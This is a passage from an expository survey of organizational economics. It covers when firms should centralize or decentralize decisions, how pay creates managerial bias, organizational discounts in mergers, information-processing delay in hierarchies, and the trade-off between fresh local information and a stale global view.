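### Why the gap rises and then falls

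As the equal divisions showed, centralization's lead over decentralization shrinks again when coordination becomes very important. The same happens if only one division becomes more dependent. Keep the phone's dependency at 0.1 and raise the watch's. The difference between the two structures, as a percentage of the first-best loss, is:

| Dependency of the watch | Better structure | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
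| 0.1 | Decentralization | 5.0% |
| 0.4 | Centralization | 10.5% |
| 0.7 | Centralization | 15.1% |
| 0.95 | Centralization | 4.3% |

When neither division needs the other, the structures perform alike. As the watch's dependency rises, the watch manager still wants to please watch buyers but also needs to match a phone designed with little regard for the watch. An impartial headquarters helps most in this intermediate range. When r is close to 1, the watch manager is willing to match almost any phone design, so headquarters has little left to settle. Rantakari concludes that coordination is difficult only when it competes with adaptation, and that "importance of coordination" is too coarse a criterion for choosing a structure.

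### When one market is more volatile

As a division's local conditions become more variable, its manager should be more likely to control either division's design, and headquarters should be more likely to control the other division's design.

Suppose both divisions have a dependency of 0.2. If their markets are equally volatile, headquarters should make both decisions, with a loss of 0.2316. If 90 per cent of the variance is in one market, the manager there should choose that division's design and headquarters should choose the other. The loss is then 0.2285, compared with 0.2316 under full centralization. The manager in the volatile market has the information that matters most, and much of it would be lost on the way to headquarters. The manager in the calmer market has less to report, so less is lost when headquarters makes that decision.

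*Organizational Design and Environmental Volatility* (Rantakari, 2013) extends this idea to how closely a firm integrates its operations and how it pays its managers. In volatile environments, firms have loosely integrated operations, decentralized decisions and pay based mainly on divisional results.

### Does a dependent division stop caring about its own customers?

The case for directional authority depends on an assumption in Rantakari's loss formula that a division's weights on matching the other division and on serving its own buyers add up to 1. A watch division that cares more about matching the phone must therefore care less about its own buyers. In the formula of Alonso and colleagues, a division can need coordination more while caring about its customers as much as before.

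Suppose the phone division doesn't need to match the watch at all, and the watch division needs a match so badly that nothing else affects its decision. Watch buyers' tastes still matter as much to the company's profit as phone buyers' tastes. The best common design is halfway between the two ideals, and with it the company loses 0.50 if the variances add up to 1. If selfish managers each decide, the phone manager chooses the phone buyers' ideal and the watch manager copies it, so the company loses 1.00. Giving the phone manager directional authority has the same result. If headquarters decides, it compromises between exaggerated reports, and the company loses about 0.57.

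Rantakari confirms that with this second formula, directional authority can be the best of the four structures only if the divisions also differ in volatility or in how much adaptation matters to them. Headquarters should take over the more dependent division's design only if managers are not completely selfish. Taking over only the less dependent division's design remains useful.

Before putting a small unit under a larger neighbor, a company should therefore consider how much the unit's own customers matter, not just how much the unit needs the neighbor.

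When the divisions' needs differ, Alonso and colleagues find that centralization is better if coordination is important enough to even one division, however small the managers' bias toward their own divisions. But for any given needs, decentralization is better if the bias is small enough. Rantakari reaches a similar conclusion. As managers put more weight on each other's results, both full centralization and centralizing only the less dependent division's design stop being the best structure before the bias disappears.

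### Letting one division go first

Managers don't always decide at the same time. Alonso and colleagues consider a company in which manager 2 sends manager 1 a message, manager 1 chooses a design, and manager 2 sees that design before choosing the other one. Manager 2 no longer has to guess what manager 1 will do, so one might expect decentralization to work better.

Letting one manager decide first favors centralization when the markets are equally volatile and δ is large. Suppose δ = 10 and λ = 0.75, and both managers know that tastes are θ1 = 1 and θ2 = 0. If they decide simultaneously, they choose 0.52 and 0.48, and the company loses 0.49, almost the same as under the first best. If manager 1 goes first, the designs are 0.74 and 0.69, and the company loses 0.59. Manager 1 knows that manager 2 will have to follow, so manager 1 adapts too much to the home market. As δ grows without limit,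 simultaneous decisions converge on the midpoint between the two markets' tastes, but when one manager goes first, both designs converge on a point three-quarters of the way from the other market's tastes to the first mover's.

This also makes the second manager's message less reliable. As δ grows without limit, that manager would want the first manager to believe that tastes in the second market are three times as unusual as they are. A manager reporting to headquarters would want to exaggerate only by a factor of 1.5.

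Decentralization still does better at any finite δ if the bias is small enough, because then, as before, only the loss from poor information matters. That loss is 2δ/(1 + 2δ) times as large as under headquarters, a ratio that is two-thirds at δ = 1 and always below 1. Under headquarters, information about both markets is lost when managers report it, whereas here the second manager can see the first manager's design, so only one message has to be believed.

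It helps if the manager with the more volatile market goes first. If that market accounts for two-thirds of the total variance, the loss from poor information is at most two-thirds of what it would be if headquarters decided, however large δ becomes.

### Divisions of unequal size

Alonso and colleagues treat differences in the divisions' size separately from differences in their need to coordinate. They multiply one division's profit by 2α and the other's by 2(1 − α), so at α = 0.8 the first division counts four times as much as the second. Both managers again decide at the same time. When managers are slightly biased toward their own divisions, decentralization is better only if α is not too large.

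The size difference at which decentralization stops being better depends on δ. With a very slight bias and equally volatile markets, decentralization is better at δ = 1 as long as the larger division has less than about 2.6 times the weight of the smaller one. At δ = 10, the limit is only about 1.35 times.

Unequal size hurts decentralization because the small division's design should mostly follow the large division's market, and the small division's manager has to learn about that market from a rival, the large division's manager. Headquarters shares most of the large division's interests. When the large division counts four times as much as the small one and δ = 1, its manager wants to exaggerate about 3.3 times as much to the other manager as to headquarters. For equal divisions, the ratio is 1.8. Small bias is therefore a weaker argument for decentralization when one division dominates.

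### Should one division ever decide for both?

Rantakari's directional authority can be the best of his four structures only because the main comparison requires managers who hold separate decisions to choose simultaneously. This is consistent with the article by Alonso and colleagues, which notes that centralizing both decisions in one division is always worse than letting the managers decide in sequence. Rantakari's thesis reports the same result.

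The phone company does better when its managers decide in sequence. If the phone manager goes first, the phone is still almost exactly what phone buyers want. The watch manager sees the phone design and moves the watch design 5 per cent of the way from it towards the watch buyers' ideal. The company's loss is about 0.0477, compared with 0.0500 when the phone manager chooses both designs. The phone manager determines where the designs meet in either case, but only the watch manager knows how to adjust the watch.

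Another abstract of the article by Alonso and colleagues, probably from an earlier draft, recommends giving one division control when it has more private information than the other, bias is small and coordination is very important. The published article recommends sequential decisions in similar conditions. Control by one division remains relevant when the second manager can't wait to see the first design, for example because both products must go into production together.

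Some decisions also can't be divided. Deimen (2023), in *Information and Authority in Multi-Divisional Organizations*, studies a company that must choose one production quantity. The production division knows its manufacturing costs. The sales division knows its own costs and market demand, which matters to both divisions. Headquarters can choose the quantity after hearing from both divisions, or let either division choose after hearing from the other.

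Deimen finds that headquarters should often keep the decision when it gives the two divisions similar weights, and should otherwise tend to delegate to the division that matters more. But a sales division that counts for less than production may still be the right one to decide because it knows about demand. Production, which knows only its own costs, should never decide when it counts for less. Even if headquarters cares only about production's profit, sales should choose the quantity as long as production's private information isn't too important. Sales will choose a quantity that suits its own costs, but it will also respond fully to demand, which production needs as well.

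In an extension, headquarters controls how precisely each division can observe the facts. It can get better reports about demand by keeping the sales division ignorant of its own costs. Both divisions want the quantity to follow demand, so a sales manager who knows only demand has no reason to distort the report. With this option, headquarters should delegate to sales less often.

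## Who should control a shared function when managers also need motivation?

The models of the two-division company assume that managers favor their own divisions, which is a little odd because the company decides how to pay them. Dessein, Garicano and Gertner (2010) explain why a company might create this bias itself. Managers work harder when their pay depends on results they can affect, which are mostly those of their own unit, but this also gives them less reason to care about other units' results.

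The question arises in large companies that combine business units, each responsible for a product or region, with functions that serve all the units. Procter & Gamble, for example, centralizes product development but leaves sales and manufacturing to its regional units. Each shared activity is run by a functional manager, so centralizing a decision gives it to that manager rather than to an impartial headquarters. At General Electric, which centralizes purchasing, a purchasing manager chooses the suppliers instead of the chief executive, and that manager also needs a reason to work hard.

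### How pay creates the bias

Suppose the American and Japanese units each have a marketing manager, and one manufacturing manager makes both products. Standardizing the products saves k in manufacturing costs but loses Δ1 in American revenue and Δ2 in Japanese revenue. The company should standardize only when k is larger than Δ1 + Δ2. It can't write this rule into a contract, because a court couldn't tell a product that suits its market from one that only looks different. It can only pay managers shares of the costs and revenues it measures.

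Each unit of effort adds v to profit, and an effort of e costs the manager e²/2. A manufacturing manager who receives a share α of any cost savings therefore chooses e = vα. A share of 1 would produce the best level of effort. But measured costs also depend on luck, and managers who dislike risk want extra pay for bearing it, so the company sets the share below 1.

If this manager also decides whether to standardize, and has no stake in revenue, any saving is worth having and the products will always be the same. The company can correct this by adding a share γ of both units' revenues. The manager then standardizes when

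k > A × (Δ1 + Δ2), where A = γ/α

At A = 1 the manager always makes the right decision, but a share of revenue exposes the manager to luck in two markets without encouraging more effort in manufacturing. The company therefore sets A below 1 and also reduces α to limit the manager's total risk. As a result, the manager puts in less effort than one with no such decision to make, and there is too much standardization.

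The marketing managers have the opposite bias. When their pay depends only on their own unit's revenue, they gain nothing from lower manufacturing costs and object to any standardization that reduces their sales. This conflict arises because marketing needs specialists who know each market. If one person could do all the jobs, equal shares in costs and revenues would remove it.

### Three structures compared

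Suppose standardizing can save any amount from 0 to 10 million dollars with equal probability. Each of the two units independently has a 60 per cent chance of losing 4.5 million from it and otherwise loses nothing. Standardizing every time would lose 0.4 million on average, because the average saving is 5 million and the average combined loss is 5.4 million. Standardizing only when the saving exceeds the combined loss would gain 1.54 million on average.

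The company has three options:

- **Functional authority:** the manufacturing manager decides.
- **Business-unit authority:** the manufacturing manager proposes, and either marketing manager can veto the proposal.
- **Separate units:** each product has its own manufacturing manager, and nobody standardizes anything.

Under business-unit authority, the units standardize only when neither would lose by it. This happens 16 per cent of the time and saves an average of 5 million when it does, so the company's expected gain is 0.80 million. The company can keep everyone's pay tied to their own results, as it would with separate units, because no manager has to weigh anyone else's losses.

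The gain under functional authority depends on how much effort matters. The table uses the profit formulas of Dessein and colleagues, with a risk aversion of 1 and a variance of 10 for the luck in each cost and revenue figure. Gains and costs are measured relative to separate units, in millions of dollars.

| Value of a unit of effort, v | Weight on units' losses, A | Gain from standardizing | Cost of weaker effort and extra risk | Net gain, functional authority | Net gain, business-unit authority |
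|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.50 | 0.39 | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.80 |

When v is 2, effort matters little, so the company can give the manufacturing manager nearly equal stakes in costs and revenues, and the decisions are almost as good as they could be. When v is 4, the manager needs a large share of the cost savings, and an equally large share of revenue would carry too much risk. The manager therefore standardizes for any saving above 3.3 million, even when both units lose 4.5 million. Vetoes work better, although they block many worthwhile changes. When v is 10, functional authority is worse than leaving the units separate.

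In this model, giving the units a veto always beats keeping them separate, because the functional manager costs nothing to hire. Separation can be best only when a veto is impractical. Dessein and colleagues think a veto is practical in purchasing but not in manufacturing. Units that share a factory have given up control of it, whereas a unit that keeps a few buyers of its own can refuse to follow the central purchasing department.

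A large enough saving from joining the two operations (the synergy) can outweigh all of this. If standardizing could save up to 20 million, functional authority would gain at least 4.6 million regardless of the value of effort, because even a manager who always standardized would usually be right. Business-unit authority would gain only 1.6 million.

Functional authority also looks better when the function's own results are hard to measure, since the company could not have given strong incentives there anyway. It looks worse when the units' losses tend to occur together. If the probability that one unit would lose by standardizing when the other would rises from 60 to 80 per cent, business-unit authority captures 78 per cent of the possible gain instead of 52 per cent. This is because one unit less often blocks a change that would benefit the company.

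### When unit managers can hide their losses

So far everyone has known what standardizing would cost each unit. If the marketing managers alone know this cost, they have a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose a unit would lose either 1 million or 4 million from standardizing, with equal probability. A marketing manager with no stake in cost savings will always report 4 million, since that makes standardization less likely.

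The company can make the report honest by also giving the marketing manager a share of the cost savings. A false report prevents standardization in a middle range of savings, so the manager must prefer standardization on average across that range. Dessein and colleagues calculate that, with these losses, the manager's share of the savings divided by their share of the unit's revenue must be at least 0.4/A.

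The share in savings must be at least half the share in revenue if A is 0.8, and equal to it if A is 0.4. Inducing honesty costs more when the functional manager is more biased. A manager who standardizes too readily does so even when savings are small, so a marketing manager gives up little by preventing it.

The company may prefer not to pay for honest reports. The functional manager then decides without the units' information, assuming average losses, and the marketing managers keep their strong incentives. This is better when effort is important, potential savings are large or the units' losses don't vary much. Either way, hidden information makes functional authority less attractive than it appears in the table.

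### What this predicts for mergers

The model also predicts which mergers will disappoint. Chicago Booth's *Why Mergers Fail*, a plain-language account of the research, calls the gap between the possible synergy and what the company can capture an "organizational discount". In its example, a merger with a potential gain of $10 billion might earn only half as much if organizational costs are high. In the case above, even with the better of the two structures, the company loses 28 per cent of the possible gain when v is 2 and 48 per cent when v is 4.

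The discount should be larger when both firms had strong performance pay before the merger. It should also be larger when the synergy comes from many small decisions that need case-by-case judgment, rather than a few obvious ones such as closing a duplicate plant. Dessein and colleagues suggest that this is why cost savings are easier to achieve than extra revenue from selling products together. They cite a McKinsey study in which about 70 per cent of mergers missed their revenue targets and 35 per cent missed their cost targets. That fits the theory, though managers may simply be better at forecasting costs.

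The economists' company examples illustrate their argument but don't test it. The chocolate and coffee company Jacobs Suchard tried both forms of authority in the late 1980s. It planned to replace 19 national plants with six main ones and take manufacturing away from its country managers, which seems to have caused a lot of conflict. For marketing, it appointed "global brand sponsors" who could only suggest common packaging and products, and the country managers appear to have ignored many of the suggestions. The economists say they can't tell whether either change was a mistake.

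After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the FBI created a central division for counterterrorism and counterintelligence, but the field offices kept their authority and agents had the same career incentives as before. According to Dessein and colleagues, the offices shared very little as a result. Chicago Booth adds that better cooperation on terrorism might have required weaker incentives to solve ordinary crimes.

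### Bosses who coordinate too much

A centre might also lean towards coordination for reasons other than pay. In *A Theory of Firm Scope*, Hart and Holmstrom (2010) consider two units that could adopt a common technical standard. Adopting it changes each unit's profit and makes the managers' work less satisfying, because they lose independence and may have to abandon a technology they know well. If the units are separate firms, each manager considers their own unit's profit and their own satisfaction but ignores the other unit. If the units merge under an outside boss, the boss considers both units' profits but ignores the managers' satisfaction.

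The two arrangements therefore lead to opposite mistakes. Suppose the standard reduces each manager's satisfaction by the equivalent of 2 million dollars. Employees who don't get their way also work less willingly, so the boss loses 20 per cent of whatever they feel they have lost.

| Change in profit, unit A and unit B | Total gain, counting satisfaction | Separate firms | Merged firm |
|---|---|---|---|
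| +5 and +1 | +2 | B refuses, so nothing changes | Boss adopts; gain of 1.2 after the loss of goodwill |
| +3 and 0 | −1 | B refuses, which is right | Boss adopts; loss of 1.8 |

The boss adopts the standard in both cases because the extra profit exceeds the 0.8 million that resentment costs. Separate firms coordinate too little and merged firms too much. A boss who delegates the decision to the unit managers comes closer to the right amount, because taking it back would anger them even more, so the boss does that only when a lot of profit is at stake. However, Hart and Holmstrom prove that delegation can be strictly the best arrangement only when the payoffs are uncertain in advance.

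One application of the model is Cisco's purchase of StrataCom. Cisco made network equipment, and StrataCom led in a new transmission technology. Cisco bought StrataCom after the two companies apparently failed to coordinate their products as separate firms.

In *A Theory of Firm Scope*, the centre overrides people because it ignores their losses. In Hart and Moore's (2005) *On the Design of Hierarchies*, the centre overrides them because it is senior. Specialists think about how to use one asset, and coordinators think about how to use two together. Only one idea can go ahead on each asset, and the most senior person with an idea for it decides how it is used, whatever the others' ideas are worth.

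Suppose four people look after two assets. A specialist has a useful idea half the time, worth 10. Finding a good way to combine assets is harder, so a coordinator has an idea only a fifth of the time. The best structure depends on what a coordinating idea is worth:

| Value of a coordinating idea | Best structure |
|---|---|
| Below about 24 | Two separate firms, each with two specialists |
| About 24 to 28 | One firm, with two coordinators senior to one specialist on each asset |
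| Above about 28 | One firm with four coordinators |

Under these assumptions, a company should never employ a coordinator who is junior to the specialists. If the coordinator's rare ideas aren't valuable enough to take priority, the company does better to use that person as another specialist. This gives some support to the view that a greater gain from coordination favors centralization, but Hart and Moore reach this result by leaving out the problems that weaken that view elsewhere. In their model, agents don't need motivating, and nobody exaggerates or has to report anything.

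### Paying everyone for the whole firm's results

Paying managers for the performance of the whole company can reduce bias, but *Resource Allocation and Firm Scope* (Friebel and Raith, 2006) shows why this is costly. In the paper's model, two division managers each develop a project, and effort makes a good project more likely. A chief executive can move resources, such as a team of engineers, to the better project. But extra engineers help a bad project too, so managers whose pay depends only on their own division's success will claim that a bad project is good.

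A simplified version shows the size of the problem. Suppose each project is good half the time, and its chance of success depends on how many engineers it has:

| Engineers | Good project | Bad project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| One team | 60% | 30% |
| Both teams | 90% | 45% |

If one project is good and the other bad, the good one should get both teams. Otherwise each should keep one. If a manager with a bad project lies about it, their average chance of success rises from 20 to 37.5 per cent, while the other division's falls from 60 to 35 per cent. To make honesty worthwhile, the company must pay each manager a bonus for the other division's success at least 70 per cent as large as the bonus for their own.

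This second bonus weakens the motive for effort. A manager who comes up with a good project takes engineers away from the other division, and so loses some of the bonus for its success. Suppose managers will make the effort only if a good project is worth $100,000 more to them than a bad one, and the company can pay only bonuses. The expected pay per manager is then:

| Arrangement | Expected pay per manager |
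|---|---|
| Separate firms, one team of engineers each | $150,000 |
| One firm, and the chief executive can see which projects are good | $86,000 |
| One firm, and bonuses can depend on what managers report | $150,000 |
| One firm, and bonuses can depend only on results | $215,000 |

If the chief executive can see the projects' quality, competition for engineers makes managers work harder for less money. If the executive has to ask the managers about quality, the company must also reward them for admitting failure. Friebel and Raith show that these two effects cancel out exactly when the company can pay for the admission directly, as they do in this example. If the company can pay only for results, merging raises the cost of motivating managers. Here, moving the engineers produces one extra success every 20 periods, so merging is worthwhile only if a success is worth more than about $2.6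 million.

The company could also save the cost of a chief executive by letting one division manager allocate the engineers. Friebel and Raith find that this is always more expensive. Managers who report to a chief executive don't know how good the other project is, so honesty only has to be worthwhile for them on average. The manager in charge knows both projects and must be willing to share engineers in every case. In the example, that manager's bonus for the other division's success would have to be 75 per cent of the bonus for their own, rather than 70 per cent. This is an argument for an impartial centre even when the managers' information is equally good.

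### Giving managers authority over each other's projects

A company that cannot fine-tune pay can still choose who decides what. Coleff and Ivars (2025), in *Organizational Design*, study two projects that can benefit each other. Each project has a specialist, and a chief executive's effort helps both. Whoever has authority over a project chooses between a selfish version, which earns profit for that project, and a cooperative version, which earns profit for the other one. Then everyone decides how hard to work. People receive a share of the profit from any project they work on and a further share from any project they control.

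A cooperative decision gives the specialist less reason to work, since the profit goes to the other project. The chief executive gets a share of both projects' profit and so still has a reason to work, but must then do most of the work. The owner and the chief executive can therefore disagree about whether cooperation is worthwhile.

Suppose all the shares are one-third, effort is equally costly for everyone, and a success earns 20 per cent more in its cooperative version. If the owner's expected profit is 100 when the chief executive controls both projects and makes selfish decisions, the alternatives are:

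| Who has authority | Decisions | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive over both | Both selfish | 100 |
| Chief executive over both | Both cooperative | 115 |
| Each specialist over their own project | Both selfish | 80 |
| Each specialist over the other's project | Both cooperative | 86 |
| Chief executive over project A, A's specialist over project B | A selfish, B cooperative | 107 |

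The owner would like the result worth 115, but a chief executive with control of both projects prefers selfish decisions because they get the specialists to share the work. The owner's best option is to give A's specialist authority over B. That specialist makes B serve A, and both the specialist and the chief executive share in the profit. Coleff and Ivars call this hierarchical delegation. It is best when the chief executive is much more productive than the specialists and the gain from cooperation is moderate. When the gain is very large, the chief executive chooses cooperation anyway, so the owner can centralize.

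If the specialists' effort is more valuable than the chief executive's, each specialist should control their own project unless the gain from cooperation is substantial, in which case they should control each other's. Here too, pay based on both projects would bring better decisions, but it would dilute everyone's reward for effort.

Coleff and Ivars use the model to interpret Facebook's 2018 reorganization. Instagram and WhatsApp had run largely independently since Facebook bought them. The company then put former Facebook executives in charge of both, and Instagram users could automatically post their stories to Facebook but not the other way round. They read this as Mark Zuckerberg keeping control of the Facebook app while Chris Cox, a long-serving Facebook executive, made the other apps serve it. The model matches the case only loosely, because by their own account Cox's new job also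 covered the Facebook app.

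## What if the centre cannot process everything in time?

Vetoes and bonus schemes deal with managers who want different things. But even when managers all want the same thing, a company may have good reason to decentralize, because reports take time to read. In the two-division company, headquarters reads two reports and acts immediately. With forty regions, it would have to read forty reports while local tastes kept changing.

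### Adding up forty reports

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as information processors with limited capacity and asks how many a firm needs to reach a decision within a given time. The standard task is to add up N numbers, such as the sales forecasts of N regions. As Cukrowski (1995) explains in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm*, a processor can add one item to its running total in each step. The item can be a raw report or another processor's total, and sending a total takes no time. The same analysis covers other tasks that can be split into parts whose results are then combined, such as finding the best of many projects.

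One processor needs 40 steps to add 40 reports. Eight processors can take five reports each and finish reading them after five steps, which leaves eight subtotals. In step 6, four processors each add a colleague's subtotal to their own. Two processors combine the remaining four subtotals in step 7, and one processor combines the last two in step 8. In general, if P processors can share N reports equally, the shortest possible time is N/P + log2 P steps, with the logarithm rounded up. For 40 reports the results are:

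| Processors | Steps until the total is ready | Items read by all processors together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 21 | 41 |
| 4 | 12 | 43 |
| 8 | 8 | 47 |
| 12 | 7 | 51 |
| 40 | 7 | 79 |

Using more than 12 processors to add 40 reports creates more work without reducing the delay. After one step, a processor's total can include only one report. In each later step, it can at most add another total as large as its own, so the number of reports it covers can at most double. It can cover at most 32 reports after six steps and 64 after seven, so adding 40 reports takes at least seven steps. For N reports, the delay is at least 1 + log2 N steps, however many processors a firm hires. Radner (1996), in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, calls this the "iron law of delay", although he describes the broader claim that delay always grows with the size of a problem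 as a folk theorem rather than a proven general result.

In the quickest arrangement, the processor at the top reads five raw reports, like everyone else, and then receives subtotals covering 5, 10 and 20 reports, so its direct subordinates are at three different levels. A more conventional hierarchy, with eight managers who each read five reports and a boss who reads only their summaries, would take 5 + 8 = 13 steps. Cukrowski quotes Radner's remark that AT&T called arrangements like the quickest one "skip-level reporting", but that they did not seem widespread. Cukrowski's explanation is that when the people who process information make mistakes or disagree about what they are looking for, the quickest structure is no longer always the best, and the best one varies from problem to problem.

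### Sharing the reading or sharing the decisions

A firm that spreads the reading over eight people has decentralized its information processing but not its decisions, since it still produces one total and makes one decision. Radner argues that large organizations have to decentralize their decisions too, because the time and cost of processing allow only a small fraction of the available information to affect any one decision. He calls it inevitable that, in all but the tiniest organizations, different people will make different decisions using different information.

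His argument shows that a large firm must decentralize something, but not how much. The minimum delay grows slowly, from 7 steps for 40 reports to 11 for a thousand and 21 for a million. Whether the delay matters depends on how long each step takes compared with how fast the facts change. If managers need a day to absorb a report, headquarters will take at least seven working days to combine 40 of them. A computer can add 40 numbers almost instantly, but an AI agent reading long reports from many others can also fall behind.

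### When reports keep coming

A headquarters that handles one batch of reports at a time cares about delay. If new batches keep arriving, it also has to worry about how many it can handle. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, compare three ways to process a batch of four items, when reading an item or a colleague's summary takes one period:

| Arrangement | Delay | Total work | Time between batches |
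|---|---|---|---|
| One manager reads everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two managers read two items each, and one then reads the other's summary | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Two managers read two items each, and a third reads both summaries | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The third manager in the last row adds one period of delay compared with the row above, but nobody is busy for more than two periods per batch, so the firm can start a new batch every two periods. This arrangement looks more like an ordinary hierarchy, with a boss who reads only what subordinates send up.

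Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, add a benefit from specialization. People absorb information faster if they always handle the same kind, but their colleagues then need time to absorb what they pass on. Suppose a generalist takes three hours to read a report on either the American or the Japanese market, while a specialist takes two hours to read one on their own market. A generalist needs six hours to read both reports. Two specialists need four hours in total, plus the time one spends reading the other's summary, so specializing saves work only if reading the summary takes less than two hours.

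Bolton and Dewatripont conclude that efficient networks are centralized and that people pass tasks to subordinates only when they are overloaded. A limit on what one person can read is therefore a reason to give the boss assistants, but not necessarily to let them decide. In Patacconi (2009), *Coordination and delay in hierarchies*, organizations that need more speed tend to have fewer levels and more direct subordinates per manager, provided that specialization brings substantial gains.

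### Decisions based on old news

Delay matters only because the facts change while people process them. In 1940 Hayek criticized proposals for socialist planning that treated the underlying economic facts as constant. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Van Zandt and Radner (1996), *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, that the practical problem was which method would adjust faster and more completely to daily changes.

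The centre can adjust faster by collecting less information. *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty* (Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt, 2001) studies a firm that forecasts a single drifting quantity, such as demand, from noisy observations. Averaging more observations removes more noise but takes longer. Suppose the firm takes a new sample of n observations every period, managers cost nothing, and the noise in each observation has variance 1. If the quantity drifts with variance v per period, the average squared error of the forecast is 1/n + v × log2 n, with the logarithm rounded up.

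When v is 0.01, the firm does best with a sample of 64 observations, and its forecast is six periods out of date. When v is 0.1, it should use eight observations, and when v is 1, it should use a single fresh one and process nothing. If managers have to be paid, the firm also needs few of them when demand hardly changes, because a small staff working slowly can keep up. Meagher and colleagues find that the largest staffs suit conditions between these extremes.

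The firm can also let lower levels make decisions, because their information is more recent. In Van Zandt (1994), *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, a head office divides a stock of a resource among n shops whose needs keep changing. The calculation takes 4 + log2 n periods even if the office has as many staff as it can use. With 64 shops, the office therefore acts on data that are 10 periods old.

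Suppose there are eight division offices, each of which divides a stock among eight shops. A division needs only 7 periods for its calculation. The head office still has to divide the total among the divisions, but it must wait for them to add up their shops' needs, so its data are 14 periods old. If a shop's needs keep 90 per cent of their distance from the average each period, 7-period-old data can predict 23 per cent of the variance in needs, compared with 12 per cent for 10-period-old data and 5 per cent for 14-period-old data. The allocation within divisions improves, but the allocation between them gets worse, and the company does 225 calculations instead of 193.

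Van Zandt finds that the three-level company typically has lower costs per shop. In this model managers share data instantly and at no cost, so the benefit of letting divisions decide comes entirely from the shorter delay. The best firm size is smaller when shops' needs change faster. Garicano and Prat survey Van Zandt's later work, including a 1999 model in which managers must allocate resources in every period using whatever information they have processed so far. They write that firms in such models remove layers of management as conditions become more turbulent, because a complete summary of stale information is of little use.

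Adding assistants can make decisions worse. In the forty-report example, all the reports arrive together, so sharing the work can only save time. When new information arrives every period, a manager who reads a subordinate's summary gives up the chance to read something newer. Van Zandt and Radner give a case in which one person should prepare each decision alone, even though extra managers are free. They compare this to a manager who would rather read today's newspaper than listen to a subordinate's account of the previous five days' news.

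### Sending less upwards

In the adding model, every report eventually affects the total at the top. In Luis Garicano's 2000 theory of knowledge hierarchies, by contrast, workers can solve most problems themselves. They learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to an expert, who may pass the hardest to another expert higher up.

Suppose each worker meets ten problems a day and an expert needs 15 minutes to deal with one, so an expert can handle 32 in an eight-hour day. If workers passed on everything, one expert could serve only about three of them. If they learn to solve 80 per cent themselves, one expert can serve 16 workers, or 32 if they learn to solve 90 per cent. But every worker then has to learn solutions to rare problems, which they will seldom use, while an expert who learns them can use them for everyone.

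In Garicano's theory, workers need to know less and experts decide more when technology makes it easier to ask an expert, but workers can decide more for themselves when it makes it easier to look up the answer.

Team theory also covers management by exception, which works in a similar way. Garicano and Prat describe people who act independently until one of them sees something abnormal and calls a meeting. Because meetings cost a fixed amount, the team must choose in advance which signals are unusual enough to justify one.

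A centre must also choose which subjects to follow. Dessein, Galeotti and Santos (2016) advise against spreading scarce attention evenly, and the model by Dessein and Santos, in which messages can get lost, helps to explain why. In that model's example with 12 specialized workers, the best adjustment to local facts is 21 per cent of a full adjustment when no messages get through, 35 per cent when half do, and 100 per cent when all do. The gain from adapting a task is proportional to these percentages.

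Suppose a firm can hear either every message about one task or half the messages about each of two. Compared with the gain from one fully adapted task, splitting attention yields about 0.71 times as much, while concentrating on one task yields 1.21 times as much, including the small adjustment the other worker makes without being heard. Extra attention is most valuable on a task that already gets a lot of it, because that task's worker adapts more and so has more to report.

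### A fresh local view or an old global one

In 1986 the economist Masahiko Aoki compared vertical and horizontal information structures in firms whose local conditions are uncertain. In a vertical structure, a centre with limited capacity to monitor and respond to events coordinates production. In a horizontal structure, workshops coordinate with each other and can react quickly, but they know less about the firm as a whole. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (Moeller and Krishnamachari, 2026) works out an exact version of this trade-off between speed and breadth of knowledge for agents who share a goal.

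Their simplest example has two sensors, whose signals vary independently around zero with the same variance, say 1. Somebody needs to estimate the current average of the two signals, using either one sensor's current reading or both sensors' readings from some time τ ago.

With one current reading, the best estimate is half of that reading. The error is half of the signal that they can't see, so the average squared error is 1/4. With both old readings, they know exactly what the average used to be, but it has since changed. The example assumes that old readings lose their value at a steady rate, described by a coherence time T. The best forecast of a signal is its old reading multiplied by e^(−τ/T), so after one coherence time it keeps 37 per cent of the reading. The average of the two signals has variance 1/2, so the squared error from using the old pair is

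1/2 × (1 − e^(−2τ/T))

This is 0.09 when the readings are 0.1 coherence times old and 0.43 when they are one coherence time old. It reaches 1/4 when τ = T × (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35T. With a coherence time of ten weeks, for example, one current reading is better than two that are more than about three and a half weeks old.

The general condition depends on how much an agent's own reading leaves out. Let η be the share of the avoidable loss that remains when every agent acts only on a fresh view of its own conditions. The avoidable loss is the difference between what agents lose when they know nothing and when they know everything. Fresh local information is better than a complete but old view if

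τ/T > 1/2 × ln(1/(1 − η))

In the two-sensor example, η is 1/2. If η is zero, each agent already knows everything it needs, so waiting for a wider view is never worthwhile.

The condition also applies to the two-division company if its managers are unbiased and tastes in both markets drift at the same rate. The fresh local view is then the view of managers who know their own markets but don't talk to each other, and their η is (2δ/(1 + 2δ))².

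| Need for coordination δ | Share of the avoidable loss that remains with fresh local views (η) | Age at which a complete view becomes worse than fresh local views |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 coherence times |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.29 coherence times |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.19 coherence times |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2.31 coherence times |

A stronger need for coordination therefore makes it worth waiting longer for a complete view, but the worthwhile wait grows much more slowly than δ. Increasing δ from 10 to 100 lengthens it by only a little over one coherence time.

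Moeller and Krishnamachari find the same effect in a model where any number of agents draw on a shared resource. If the cost of their combined use matters as much as each agent's own cost, the threshold is 0.14 coherence times for two agents and approaches 0.35 as the number of agents grows.

Agents can also look part of the way across a network, but the information gets older with each additional step. Moeller and Krishnamachari simulate a ring of 64 agents and vary only how far away an event can be and still matter to an agent's choice. As this reach increases from 0.7 to 6 steps, the best distance to look rises from one step to five. How far an agent should look therefore depends on the decision as well as on the speed of the network.

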